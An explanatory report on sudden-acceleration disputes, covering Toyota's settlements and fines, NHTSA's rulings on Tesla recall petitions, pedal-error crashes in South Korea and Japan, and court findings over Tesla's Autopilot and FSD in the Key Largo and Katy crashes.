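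The penalty was about 0.65 percent of Toyota's revenue from cars in the year to March 2010, or a little over two days' worth. Even so, it was far larger than the fines NHTSA could impose. The agency had collected more than $66 million from Toyota in all. WardsAuto lists a $16.4 million fine in April 2010 for reporting the sticking pedals five months late, and another of the same size that December for the slow recall over trapped pedals. The April fine was about $7 per car with a suspect pedal. If a company can save $100 million by avoiding a recall and risks only a $16.4 million fine, it has a financial reason to stall. Viswanatha, Ingram and Klayman (2014), in *Toyota's $1.2 billion settlement may be model for U.S. probe into GM*, reported that the deal could guide prosecutors investigating General Motors over faulty ignition switches.

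Toyota also settled with owners whose cars had never surged but who said the scare had lowered the cars' value. Barr called this a billion-dollar settlement in a statement that Benjaminson (2014) reposted on her blog. Audi owners had fought for 26 years over the same kind of drop in value and lost. Because Toyota settled, no court ruled on whether a hidden electronic defect had made the cars worth less.

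### Why the findings can differ

| Who decided | Question | Standard | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal jury, Minnesota | Was Lee guilty of vehicular homicide? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, but a court later threw out the verdict |
| Civil jury, Minnesota, 2015 | Did a design defect help to cause Lee's crash? | More likely than not | Yes, with Toyota 60 percent at fault |
| Civil jury, Oklahoma, 2013 | Did defective software cause Bookout's crash? | More likely than not | Yes |
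| Federal prosecutors, 2014 | Did Toyota mislead the public about its pedals? | Toyota admitted the facts | Yes |
| NASA, 2011 | Were the electronics a likely cause of the large surges owners reported? | Engineering judgment | It found no evidence that they were |

The Oklahoma jury's verdict is compatible with NASA's findings. A fault that caused one in a thousand surges would explain few of the owners' complaints but could still have caused a particular crash. A jury also has to decide the case in front of it, whereas NASA's engineers could report that they had found no proof and leave open the possibility of a rare fault.

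The civil standard also accepts many mistakes. If the car is 55 percent likely to be at fault in each of 100 lawsuits, jurors who apply the standard perfectly will find against the company all 100 times, although its cars caused only about 55 of the crashes. Courts accept this because they consider wrongly making a company pay no worse than wrongly leaving an injured person with nothing. The standard is a reasonable way to divide losses, but it makes a verdict against a carmaker weak evidence about the rest of its cars.

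In the criminal case, prosecutors needed to show that Toyota had deceived people about defects it knew of, not what had caused any disputed crash. That deception is a good reason to distrust Toyota's assurances about its electronics, but it does not show that the electronics were faulty.

Some of the disagreements are real, though. Toyota's program cannot have used both 41 percent and 94 percent of its stack in the worst case, and the memory either corrected its own errors or did not. These were the easiest parts of the dispute to settle, but other engineers could not check Barr's figures against the code because he worked under confidentiality agreements and his report of some 800 pages was not available outside the court system.

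### What buyers did

In *Sudden Unintended Used‐Price Deceleration*, Hammond (2013), an economist at North Carolina State University, measured how far the scare lowered the price of used Toyotas. He chose used cars because carmakers can hide a fall in demand for new ones with discounts and advertising. He compared the change in Toyota prices with the change for other major makes over the same period. If Toyotas lost 5 percent of their value while similar cars lost 3 percent, for example, this method would attribute the difference of two percentage points to the recalls. It works only if Toyota prices would have changed by the same percentage as the other makes' without the scare.

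He found a drop of about 2 percent in used prices, small enough to be due to chance. NC State's *Toyota Recalls Made No Dent On Their Brand* reports that the first recall came in November 2009 and the decline had leveled out by January 2010. The timing is surprising, because Toyota stopped selling eight models only on January 26, and the hearings began a month later. The worst of the publicity seems to have had no lasting effect on used prices.

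Hammond did a similar analysis of the Audis recalled in 1986 and found that they had lost more than 16 percent of their value in six months relative to comparable cars. That is far less than the halving that dealers and campaigners described at the time, which suggests that they were quoting the worst cases, but it is still eight times the Toyota figure. On a $15,000 car, an Audi owner would have lost more than $2,400 and a Toyota owner about $300, if Toyota owners lost anything.

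This makes the owners' settlement look generous. If about five million recalled Toyotas, each worth $15,000, had all lost 2 percent of their value, the total loss would have been $1.5 billion, roughly the size of the settlement. But the dip lasted about two months, so only people who sold during that time would have lost money. The settlement makes more sense as the price of ending a lawsuit that could have gone badly for Toyota than as a measure of what owners had lost.

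Hammond attributes the difference between the companies to how firmly established their reputations were, more than to a reputation for quality, which the university's press release stresses. Suppose a buyer has known 50 trouble-free Toyotas and two trouble-free Audis, and then hears of one runaway car of each make. She now knows of trouble in one Toyota out of 51 but one Audi out of three, so the news should worry her much more about the Audi, even if she had thought both makes equally good.

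Reputation is probably part of the explanation, but the cars also differed in how often drivers reported trouble. According to WardsAuto, NHTSA received 3,054 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas between 1998 and 2010. Even if all of them came from only five million cars, the rate would be about 60 per 100,000 cars. By October 1988, Audi 5000s had 556 reported accidents per 100,000 cars, so buyers had more reason to avoid them. Toyota could also show customers a reshaped pedal or a new mat, while Audi spent years unable to name a fault that explained most of the accidents. Two companies are too few to tell how much each difference contributed.

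Toyota's American sales fell by 0.4 percent in 2010, while the American market grew by about a tenth. Toyota therefore sold roughly 10 percent fewer cars than if it had kept pace. Some of that shortfall may have come from the sales halt, and some from ordinary competition. The loss was serious but much smaller than Audi's, whose sales fell by two thirds in three years, and Toyota still outsold General Motors worldwide.

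Investors reacted more strongly than used-car buyers. Toyota's shares dropped sharply after the pedal recall of January 2010 and rose when the government published NASA's findings the next year. The share price is a poor measure of drivers' opinion of the cars, because it also reflects the fines, repairs and lawsuits investors expect the company to pay for.

### Brake override and the stop button

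The Saylor crash had exposed two problems that a rule could fix. The Lexus had no brake override, the software that cuts engine power when the driver brakes with the accelerator down, and the driver had to hold the start button for three seconds to turn off the engine while the car was moving. At 100 mph, a car travels about 440 feet in that time.

In December 2011 NHTSA proposed to standardize keyless ignition, so that pressing the button for half a second would stop the engine in any keyless car. In April 2012 it proposed to require brake override in cars with electronic throttles. Ten years later, neither proposal had become a binding rule. In 2021 Congress ordered a rule making keyless cars switch themselves off after idling too long, because people had died of carbon monoxide poisoning after leaving engines running in garages. The shift lock had likewise become compulsory because of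 a different danger from the one that led Audi to invent it.

Carmakers adopted brake override anyway. It was already common in German cars before the Toyota scare, and Toyota added it to both new and recalled cars. In a car with an electronic throttle and a brake sensor, override mainly requires extra code, so companies had little to gain by resisting it. The stop button was a harder choice, because a button that works after a brief press can also shut off the engine and power steering when a driver or passenger bumps it.

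Brake override protects a driver whose accelerator is trapped or sticking. It may also help with a software fault, but only if it runs separately from the software that failed. Barr argued that Toyota could have put such a check in the monitor chip at no cost per car, so that the chip would restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing.

Brake override cannot help a driver who never presses the brake, and the recorders that NHTSA read in 2010 showed no braking in most of the wrong-pedal crashes.

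## Crash recorders and pedal cameras, 2019–2026: Tesla, South Korea and Japan

The 2005 Camry in the Oklahoma trial had kept no record of its pedals. Teslas, like other modern cars, have an event data recorder. They also keep a log of time-stamped readings that Tesla can examine after a crash, and some save video from a front camera. Between 2021 and 2026, NHTSA denied three petitions to recall almost every Tesla in the United States.

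| | January 2021 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitioner | Brian Sparks | Costas Lakafossis | Ronald Belt |
| Cars | 662,109 | 2,259,157 | About 2.2 million |
| Claim | So many complaints must mean a defect | One-pedal driving leads drivers to press the wrong pedal | An electrical fault imitates a press of the accelerator |
| NHTSA's answer | Data from 118 crashes pointed to the drivers | Few relevant crashes, and the cars obeyed their drivers | No link between the theory and the reported crashes |
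| Time taken | About a year | Three years | Nearly three and a half years |

An electric car has no throttle plate to jam open. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021), the first refusal, describes how a Tesla turns a press of the pedal into motion. As in Toyota's system, the pedal has two sensors whose voltages must keep a fixed relationship. The voltages go to the inverter, which feeds battery power to the motor. One processor sets the motor's turning force, and another calculates it separately and can shut the inverter off if the results disagree.

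The brakes also avoid a weakness that made the Lexus in the Saylor crash so hard to stop. Their power assistance comes from an electric unit or a dedicated pump, so it doesn't depend on engine vacuum, which drops when the throttle is open. If the driver brakes while the accelerator is already down, the software cuts the motor's force to zero. If the driver presses the accelerator while already braking, the software limits the motor, and 19 to 38 pounds of force on the brake should hold the car still.

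### January 2021: 232 complaints and 118 crash records

Sparks was a well-known Tesla short-seller, according to *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026), an article on the electric-vehicle website EVXL. Short-sellers profit when a company's share price falls, which is a reason to check how he selected cases, but the complaints came from other people. He collected 232 of them, 203 involving crashes, and argued that the number alone indicated a severe malfunction.

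That is about 31 reported crashes per 100,000 cars. By late 1988, the Audi 5000's rate was about 18 times as high. The Tesla rate was not trivial, since many of the cars had not been on the road for long, but publicity had raised it. Within six weeks of NHTSA opening its review, Sparks could add 70 incidents that owners had reported since then.

NHTSA reviewed 217 crashes, including 14 that Sparks had not listed, and excluded six that it found were not sudden acceleration. In one of the six, an empty, parked Model S moved down a driveway in Lancaster, California, three times in half an hour. Sparks had called this the first case where nobody could accuse the driver of pressing the accelerator. The log showed that the car was off and its motors were producing no force. The driveway was steep and covered with fresh snow, and NHTSA concluded that the car had slid.

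The other 211 crashes happened where a driver would expect to brake, and 86 percent were in parking lots, driveways and similar tight spaces. Investigators had recorder data, logs or video for 118 of the 217. In 97 percent of the sudden-acceleration crashes with log data, the accelerator was pressed at least 85 percent of the way down. In 90 percent the driver did not brake, and in the rest the driver braked less than a second before impact.

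Service records supported the same conclusion. Among 204 of the cars in the complaints, technicians had diagnosed faults in the pedal, motor control or brakes of only two. One had a motor fault that cut the power, and the other had a pedal sensor that the force of the driver's foot had apparently broken during the crash.

If the 118 crashes were a random sample and the records were accurate, an electronic fault is unlikely to have caused more than about 3 percent of such crashes. The sample was not random, however, because data were unavailable for 80 other crashes and NHTSA had not obtained them for another 19. NHTSA accurately stated that the evidence showed pedal misapplication "in every instance in which event data was available." Its conclusion omitted that qualification and blamed drivers for the sudden-acceleration crashes in the complaints, although the agency had no data for nearly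 half of them.

One crash shows how different records can be checked against each other. In May 2019 a woman turned into her driveway in a Model 3 and hit the stone wall beside her garage door. She said the car had stopped and was waiting for the door to open when it shot forward. The log showed the car moving at about 5 mph when the accelerator went from zero to 88 percent in about a second. The driver released it 0.9 seconds before impact and braked about half a second later. The video showed that the car had never stopped and the garage doors had stayed closed.

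But the event data recorder did not register the late braking. Tesla said it could not investigate the discrepancy without an original copy of the report, and the petitioner had supplied an incomplete one. NHTSA also noticed that acceleration had the wrong sign in several Model 3 reports, so a car that was speeding up appeared to be slowing down. Tesla confirmed the error and corrected its reporting software.

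The mistake had already misled Belt. He inferred from the reversed figures for the driveway crash that a faulty brake-light switch had made the brake pedal act as an accelerator, and he thought this explained over 70 percent of sudden acceleration in Teslas. The same report showed the car's speed, the motor's speed and the accelerator position all rising together, which should have made him doubt the reversed figures. Still, the error was Tesla's, and it is a reason to check any single line of recorded data against others before accepting it.

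NHTSA also said it had found no evidence that the design of the cars made pedal errors more likely. This was the weakest of its conclusions, because none of the eight analyses it listed measured the pedals, tested drivers or compared Teslas with other makes. It found that about 51 percent of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car. That could mean that drivers need time to get used to the controls, or only that most owners had bought their cars recently.

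### March 2026: one-pedal driving

Lakafossis, an accident investigator based in Greece, accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal but argued that the design of Tesla's controls encouraged it. When a driver lifts off the accelerator, regenerative braking slows the car by using the motor as a generator, so drivers can do most of their driving with one pedal. He argued that they lose the habit of moving the right foot to the brake, and in an emergency may press the accelerator, which is already under it.

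He objected in particular that a driver could select reverse while still rolling forward, wait for the car to stop by itself and back up without touching the brake. He proposed that Tesla make drivers lift their feet from the pedals now and then and press the brake before coming to a complete stop. He cited the shift lock as proof that such a measure could work.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives several reasons for refusing the petition. Most makers of electric cars use one-pedal driving. Investigators had found only a handful of collisions that might fit the claim, and in those the cars had responded correctly to their drivers. The agency also knew of no evidence that the proposed lock would have prevented the events. The refusal removed the immediate risk of a large recall for Tesla, Sriram reported for Reuters in *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles*.

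Lakafossis never said that the cars disobeyed their drivers, so the fact that they responded correctly does not refute him. His theory is that a driver floors the accelerator by mistake and the car accelerates, which would produce the same data. Other makers' use of the same system does not refute him either, since their cars might have the same problem. NHTSA's best reason is the small number of collisions, but the agency did not explain in its closing summary how it had chosen them. NHTSA's 2021 review had covered more than 200 crashes, most of them during slow maneuvers.

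The evidence for the lock is also mixed. Shift locks had mainly prevented surges that began as the driver shifted out of Park, but many Tesla crashes began with the car already in Drive and turning into a parking space. A lock on the change between Drive and Reverse would not have prevented those crashes. Requiring drivers to brake before every stop might have prevented more, but nobody had tested it.

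EVXL defended the refusal by arguing that a defect requires the car to do something it should not, and that driver habits are a matter for researchers. NHTSA has not always defined a defect that way, since its records of the Audi recalls for pedal height and the shift lock listed no broken part. A design that makes driver mistakes more likely can therefore be a defect, but someone has to show that it does. Comparing pedal errors in electric cars with strong and weak regenerative braking would be a good start.

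EVXL also described the Sparks and Lakafossis petitions as the same theory, but Sparks blamed a malfunction and Lakafossis blamed the controls. In its published summary of the March refusal, NHTSA said that the conditions Lakafossis described did not indicate a safety defect, but it did not rule out that one-pedal driving affects errors.

### December 2026: can the pedal signal be false?

Belt's petition challenged the accuracy of the pedal data. In *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), he argued that an inverter fault could raise the accelerator reading in both the log and the event data recorder while the driver's foot was off the pedal. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), he blamed intermittent heavy demands on the car's 12-volt electrical system and asked the agency to reconsider its 2021 decision.

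Belt now had better information than he'd had for a 2018 paper, when he reconstructed a pedal log from a driver's memory of a phone call with a Tesla engineer. The result had a square shape, which Belt said no foot could have produced, but the log takes only one reading a second and could not have recorded such a shape. By 2023, hobbyists had taken Tesla inverters apart to use the motors in converted gasoline cars. One of them, Damien Maguire, had traced which pins of the main chip received the pedal signals, and Belt worked from his measurements.

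In June 2023, NHTSA agreed to decide whether to grant or deny the petition, as it must for any valid petition. Green Car Reports wrongly called this a reversal of the 2021 decision.

Belt's objection deserves an answer because the log and the recorder are not independent. According to NHTSA, converters in the drive unit turn the pedal voltages into numbers and send them over the car's internal network. Both records take their numbers from that network. If something corrupts the signal before it reaches the network, the two records will agree and both will be wrong. NHTSA's assurance that the pedal position changes only when something pushes the pedal concerns the sensors, but Belt alleged a fault further along the signal path.

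As with Toyota's recorders, the brake readings are the best check on the driver's account, and in nine out of ten crashes in the 2021 review they showed no braking. For the driver's account to be true, another fault would also have had to erase the braking from the record.

This argument is less decisive in very short crashes. If a false signal arrives while a driver is coasting toward a wall with both feet off the pedals, and the car hits the wall a second and a half later, the driver may not have reached the brake. The record would then look just like a pedal error, although the driver could not truthfully say that the brake had been down throughout. Electric power steering also draws a lot of current in slow, tight turns, so a theory about the 12-volt supply could explain why so many crashes happen in parking lots.

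NHTSA closed the case on December 4, 2026, after considering the petition, additions Belt made until mid-2025, complaints and information from Tesla (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*). The agency found "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis with reports of sudden unintended acceleration." Driver error was the likely cause of the incidents, according to *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). The finding makes the fault Belt proposed an unlikely explanation for the reported crashes, but it does not prove that the fault could never occur.

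A log can also correctly show the accelerator pressed to the floor when no foot is pressing it. In April 2024 Tesla recalled 3,878 Cybertrucks because the pad on the accelerator could come loose and jam the pedal against the trim. As with Toyota's floor mats, an investigator would need to inspect the pedal, or find that the driver had been braking at the same time, to identify the jam.

### Who holds the data

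Much of the evidence in these cases came from the company under suspicion. For the petition on one-pedal driving, NHTSA (2023) asked Tesla's director of field quality for information. In the driveway crash, Tesla supplied the log and the video and sent the owner a letter summarizing the log. She could obtain a report from the event data recorder, but she depended on Tesla's reading of the more detailed log.

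Nothing in the 2021 review suggests that Tesla altered data, and convincing alterations would have had to match the video, the recorder and the damage. But Toyota gave NHTSA false information for months about a sticking pedal, so regulators have reason not to rely on a manufacturer's word alone. Owners who can download their complete logs could have an outside engineer check them. Belt's early errors illustrate another problem with the present arrangement, which is that critics without access to the logs have to guess, and the agency can then dismiss their guesses as uninformed.

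### Gangneung and Seoul City Hall

In South Korea the same dispute became a national political issue. In December 2022 a woman in her sixties was driving her 12-year-old grandson, Lee Do-hyun, in Gangneung when her SsangYong Tivoli sped out of control and crashed, killing him. The car's recorder showed the accelerator fully pressed in the last five seconds. The family answered that the speed had risen by only a few kilometers per hour in that time, too little for a car at full power, and sued the manufacturer, now called KG Mobility.

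The police decided not to refer the grandmother to prosecutors. In May 2025 a court in Gangneung rejected the family's claim, concluding that she had probably pressed the accelerator by mistake. The two decisions are compatible, because in the civil case the family had to show that the car was at fault. The family appealed.

South Korea's product liability law already lets a court presume a defect if the injured person shows, among other things, that the accident happened during normal use. In these crashes, that means showing that the driver was not flooring the accelerator, which is the point in dispute. Do-hyun's family therefore campaigned for a law that would make the manufacturer prove that the car was not defective. The National Assembly's term ended in 2024 without a vote on the bill, and members introduced new versions in the next term.

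The proposal would help families who lack access to the software or money for experts. It would also require a manufacturer to prove a negative, which NASA could not do for Toyota. The outcome would still depend on whether the court trusted the recorder. The company would usually win if it did, but would otherwise have almost no way to win.

On July 1, 2024, a 68-year-old professional driver left a hotel garage near Seoul City Hall, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and killed nine people. He said the brakes had not worked. The National Forensic Service, the state's crime laboratory, found that the car's recorder showed heavy use of the accelerator and no braking. It also found the pattern of the accelerator pedal on the sole of his right shoe, a mark that no electrical fault could have made. In February 2025 a court sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison, and an appeals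 court reduced the term to five years that August.

Many South Korean drivers responded by buying dashboard cameras that also film the pedals. After an earlier crash in Seoul, a taxi driver insisted that he had been braking, but investigators saw in his pedal camera footage that he had pressed the accelerator repeatedly and never touched the brake.

A pedal camera avoids Belt's objection because it films the driver's foot without relying on the car's sensors. A clear video of a foot on the brake while the car gains speed would be better evidence of a defect than any owner has yet produced. Drivers have little reason to publish video of their own mistakes but a strong reason to publish proof against a manufacturer. If pedal cameras become common and no such proof appears, its absence will count against the theory of a hidden fault.

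### Longer records

The Gangneung dispute was partly about what had happened before the five seconds on the recorder. American recorders have usually covered five seconds too. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule that lengthens the record to 20 seconds and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten. As issued, the rule gives most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

The higher rate matters even in short crashes, because a late press of the brake can fall between two readings half a second apart. The Model 3 driver in the driveway braked about 0.4 seconds before impact. A longer record would show whether a driver had been switching normally between the pedals before the surge. That record would still come from the car's own sensors, so it would not settle a dispute over whether a signal was false.

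### Ikebukuro and devices that limit acceleration

Japan has focused more on preventing the error. In April 2019 Kozo Iizuka, an 87-year-old former senior government official, lost control of his Toyota Prius in the Ikebukuro district of Tokyo. The car killed a 31-year-old woman, Mana Matsunaga, and her three-year-old daughter, Riko, and injured several other people. At his trial Iizuka blamed the car. In September 2021 the Tokyo District Court found that he had kept pressing the accelerator, thinking it was the brake, and sentenced him to five years in prison. He did not appeal.

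The crash increased public pressure on older drivers to give up their licenses and on carmakers to fit devices that suppress sudden acceleration. The usual kind uses sensors to detect a wall or other obstacle close to the car, and cuts the power if the driver then stamps on the accelerator. Some devices, including ones that owners can add to older cars, respond to an abrupt press alone. Japan has decided to require the technology in new cars with automatic gearboxes, and South Korea has proposed a similar requirement. A United Nations regulation now sets a common test for these devices.

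Tesla's cars already had software for the same purpose. The 2021 review found that it had activated in about 13 percent of the sudden-acceleration crashes with logs but had not prevented them. Tesla had designed the original version for a car moving straight toward an obstacle, but in most of the crashes the driver had turned the steering wheel by half a turn or more. The 13 percent does not measure how well the software works, because it leaves out any crashes the software prevented. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the crash rates of similar cars with and without the software.

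A device that detects nearby obstacles suits the parking-lot crashes common in the complaint files. It would have done much less at Ikebukuro or Seoul City Hall, where the cars gathered speed along open streets.

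## Cars that partly drive themselves, 2018–2026: crash findings and blame

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick front of a house. Martha Avila, 76, was standing in the front room and died of her injuries. The driver, Michael Butler, 44, who had been delivering food, told police that the car was driving itself.

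Drivers in the earlier cases had also blamed the car, but their accounts depended on a hidden fault in a pedal, throttle or inverter. Butler's car had software that normally steered, braked and accelerated, so people could believe him without assuming a fault.

Tesla sells two such systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, also makes turns and obeys traffic signals. Both are driver assistance systems, which the engineering standards body SAE International calls Level 2, and the driver remains responsible at all times. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the FSD name after regulators and others complained that the original name was misleading.

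### Katy: the headlines and the pedal

The sheriff's office almost immediately announced that Butler had been operating the car "with an automated driving assistance system", without saying that this was only his account. *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into Texas house, woman killed* (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026) qualified the claim in its headline. Two days later, *Tesla in autopilot mode left roadway and crashed into home* (Hoyos, 2026) attributed the claim to officials and called the car a "rogue Tesla".

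On June 22, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, wrote on social media that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, that the car had reached 73 mph and that the pedal was still down after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next day the sheriff's office said it had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction (ABC13 Houston, *No evidence of mechanical malfunction found after Tesla crash that killed grandmother*, 2026). Tesla had again examined the evidence first, and it chose which readings to publish while police were still investigating.

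Later evidence supported those readings. On July 1 the sheriff announced a manslaughter charge, and KPRC (2026), a Houston television station, described the affidavit behind it. Investigators had used the car's crash recorder, its cameras and Butler's phone. By their account, the Tesla slowed almost to a stop and Butler pressed the accelerator. As the car approached a turn, the software switched on the turn signal, but Butler pressed harder until the pedal was on the floor, and the car went straight on. He had not braked in the minute before the crash. Investigators found no stuck pedal and no floor mat in the way.

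The NTSB published its first findings on July 15. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), Butler had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and the car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The board said that these findings were preliminary and that it had not yet determined the probable cause. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) represented the findings fairly. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* overstated them in its summary, which said the NTSB had found that the driver "caused" the crash.

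Nobody has established why Butler pressed the pedal. One possibility is impatience. According to *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* (Chen, 2026), he had searched the web weeks earlier to complain about FSD, which he found too timid. Impatience would explain the first press but hardly why he held 73 mph toward a house. He may also have lost consciousness. According to *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (Reuters, 2026), he told investigators that he changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". Tests showed no seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs, but a faint or a moment of sleep may not leave a trace. But a camera had filmed him walking normally back to the car at about 8:02 p.m., and the crash came at about 8:03.

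Butler may have pressed the wrong pedal. His steady climb to full throttle looks less like a startled driver stamping on the pedal than the jump to 88 percent in the Model 3 that hit a wall in 2019. But drivers who think they are braking push harder as the car speeds up, and they often keep pushing after the impact. Whether he thought he was braking matters for the criminal case, because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Someone who sincerely believed he was braking did not do that. In mid-July Butler had not entered a plea and was due to be arraigned in August, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Avila's family has sued both him and Tesla.

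It is also unclear what the software was doing once Butler pressed the accelerator. In the NTSB's account, FSD was both engaged and overridden, so Butler could truthfully say it was on and Tesla could truthfully say he had overridden it. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* warns that "overridden" may mislead, because in an older Tesla system pressing the accelerator suspended only the speed control, and the car kept steering. Investigators can find out whether FSD does the same, and can ask why software that had recognized a turn let the car accelerate through it. Drivers must be able to override the software, for example to get out of a truck's way, but they don't need to be able to accelerate into a house at the end of the road. Tesla already has software meant to limit power when a driver floors the pedal toward an obstacle.

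The first account of an earlier Texas crash was wrong. In April 2021 a Model S crashed near Spring, also in the Houston area, killing two men. A local constable said he was "100% certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to CleanTechnica (2021). Within a month the NTSB (2021) had tested a similar car at the scene, and its early findings suggested otherwise. The board's final report in 2023 found that a driver had been behind the wheel and blamed speed and alcohol.

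### Key Largo: a jury divides the fault

Tesla could still be found liable even though Butler was pressing the accelerator, because a jury had already held the company partly liable in a case where the driver had also overridden the speed control.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot on. These facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sets out what the two sides agreed on before trial. Autopilot's speed was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator, never more than 20 percent, and went 62 mph while the car kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. At the T intersection where the road ended, the Tesla ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which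 struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

McGee blamed himself immediately. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the 911 operator. He later testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, but that he had thought the car would stop rather than hit a parked vehicle.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and never braked. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off and showed a message on the screen, which didn't help the driver because he had his head down.

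The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them switch it on almost anywhere.

The evidence on attention was stronger still. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", which the system issues when a driver ignores its warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the final trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all of this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

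The argument about braking depends on distance. A video reconstructed from the car's data shows the Tesla detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and needs roughly 140 feet to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. If those were the first detections, automatic braking could barely have prevented the crash, though it would have made the impact much less violent, and a chime would have come too late for a driver who had to sit up before he could brake. The plaintiffs could reply that Tesla's manual describes a collision warning with a range of up to 525 feet, which is nearly six seconds at that speed. McGee would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds.

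Tesla had a serious defense on causation. People drop phones in cars without Autopilot, and drivers without it also run that stop sign. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that they could not know whether McGee would have looked away in an ordinary car. Even so, in August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately and had paid a $1,000 fine for the crash.

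In 2023 a jury had found Autopilot not at fault in the first case over a death to reach trial (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit*). The Key Largo victims may have had a stronger case because they were not in the car. A jury can decide that an owner knew what he had bought, but Benavides Leon had not agreed to anything.

### The missing snapshot

A dispute over evidence also set the Florida trial apart. Seconds after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of camera and sensor data, then marked its own copy for deletion. In an April 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) found that Tesla had the complete package, despite maintaining throughout the exchange of evidence that it had never received it.

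Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the plaintiffs recovered the data. In 2019 a police investigator took the car's computer to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who takes apart Autopilot computers as a hobby. Tesla suggested simply switching the unit on, but he objected because that could start an update and overwrite the evidence. Working from a copy, he found the deleted files within minutes, along with the message confirming that Tesla had received them.

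Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, called the company "clumsy" and said the video helped its case because it showed how much time McGee had. The judge, Beth Bloom, found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made it pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering them. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Washington Post that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". This is one anonymous opinion from the side with a reason to blame a distraction, but it is plausible because punitive damages are meant to punish conduct. In October 2025 a Florida state judge also sanctioned Tesla in a different fatal-crash suit for repeatedly failing to produce test documents (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*).

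Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

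On July 9 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups asked the court to reverse the verdict. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, that Florida law judges a product by the standards of its time, and that braking for objects outside the lane would also make cars brake for things that aren't there. If juries punish a company for adding one safety feature without adding three more, companies may add none. Those are good arguments against requiring automatic braking for objects beside the road. They are weaker against the claim about limiting where Autopilot would work, since Tesla had already set those limits in its manual and only had to make the software follow them. The groups also say that McGee "overrode every safety feature". The trial court's order does not support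 this, because the car was still steering and the two sides disputed whether emergency braking was off.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed their own brief the same day. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's net compensatory damages. That would cut them from $200 million to about $130 million. The punitive award is already well under three times the full $129 million in compensation, so the cut of roughly $70 million depends on using the net figure.

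### NHTSA's inquiries

NHTSA can investigate whether a system lets millions of drivers stop paying attention, whereas a jury hears about one driver's 23 strikeouts. In 2021 the agency opened an investigation of Autopilot after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It also ordered carmakers to report serious crashes in which driver assistance had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. That window keeps a crash in the count even if the system shuts itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

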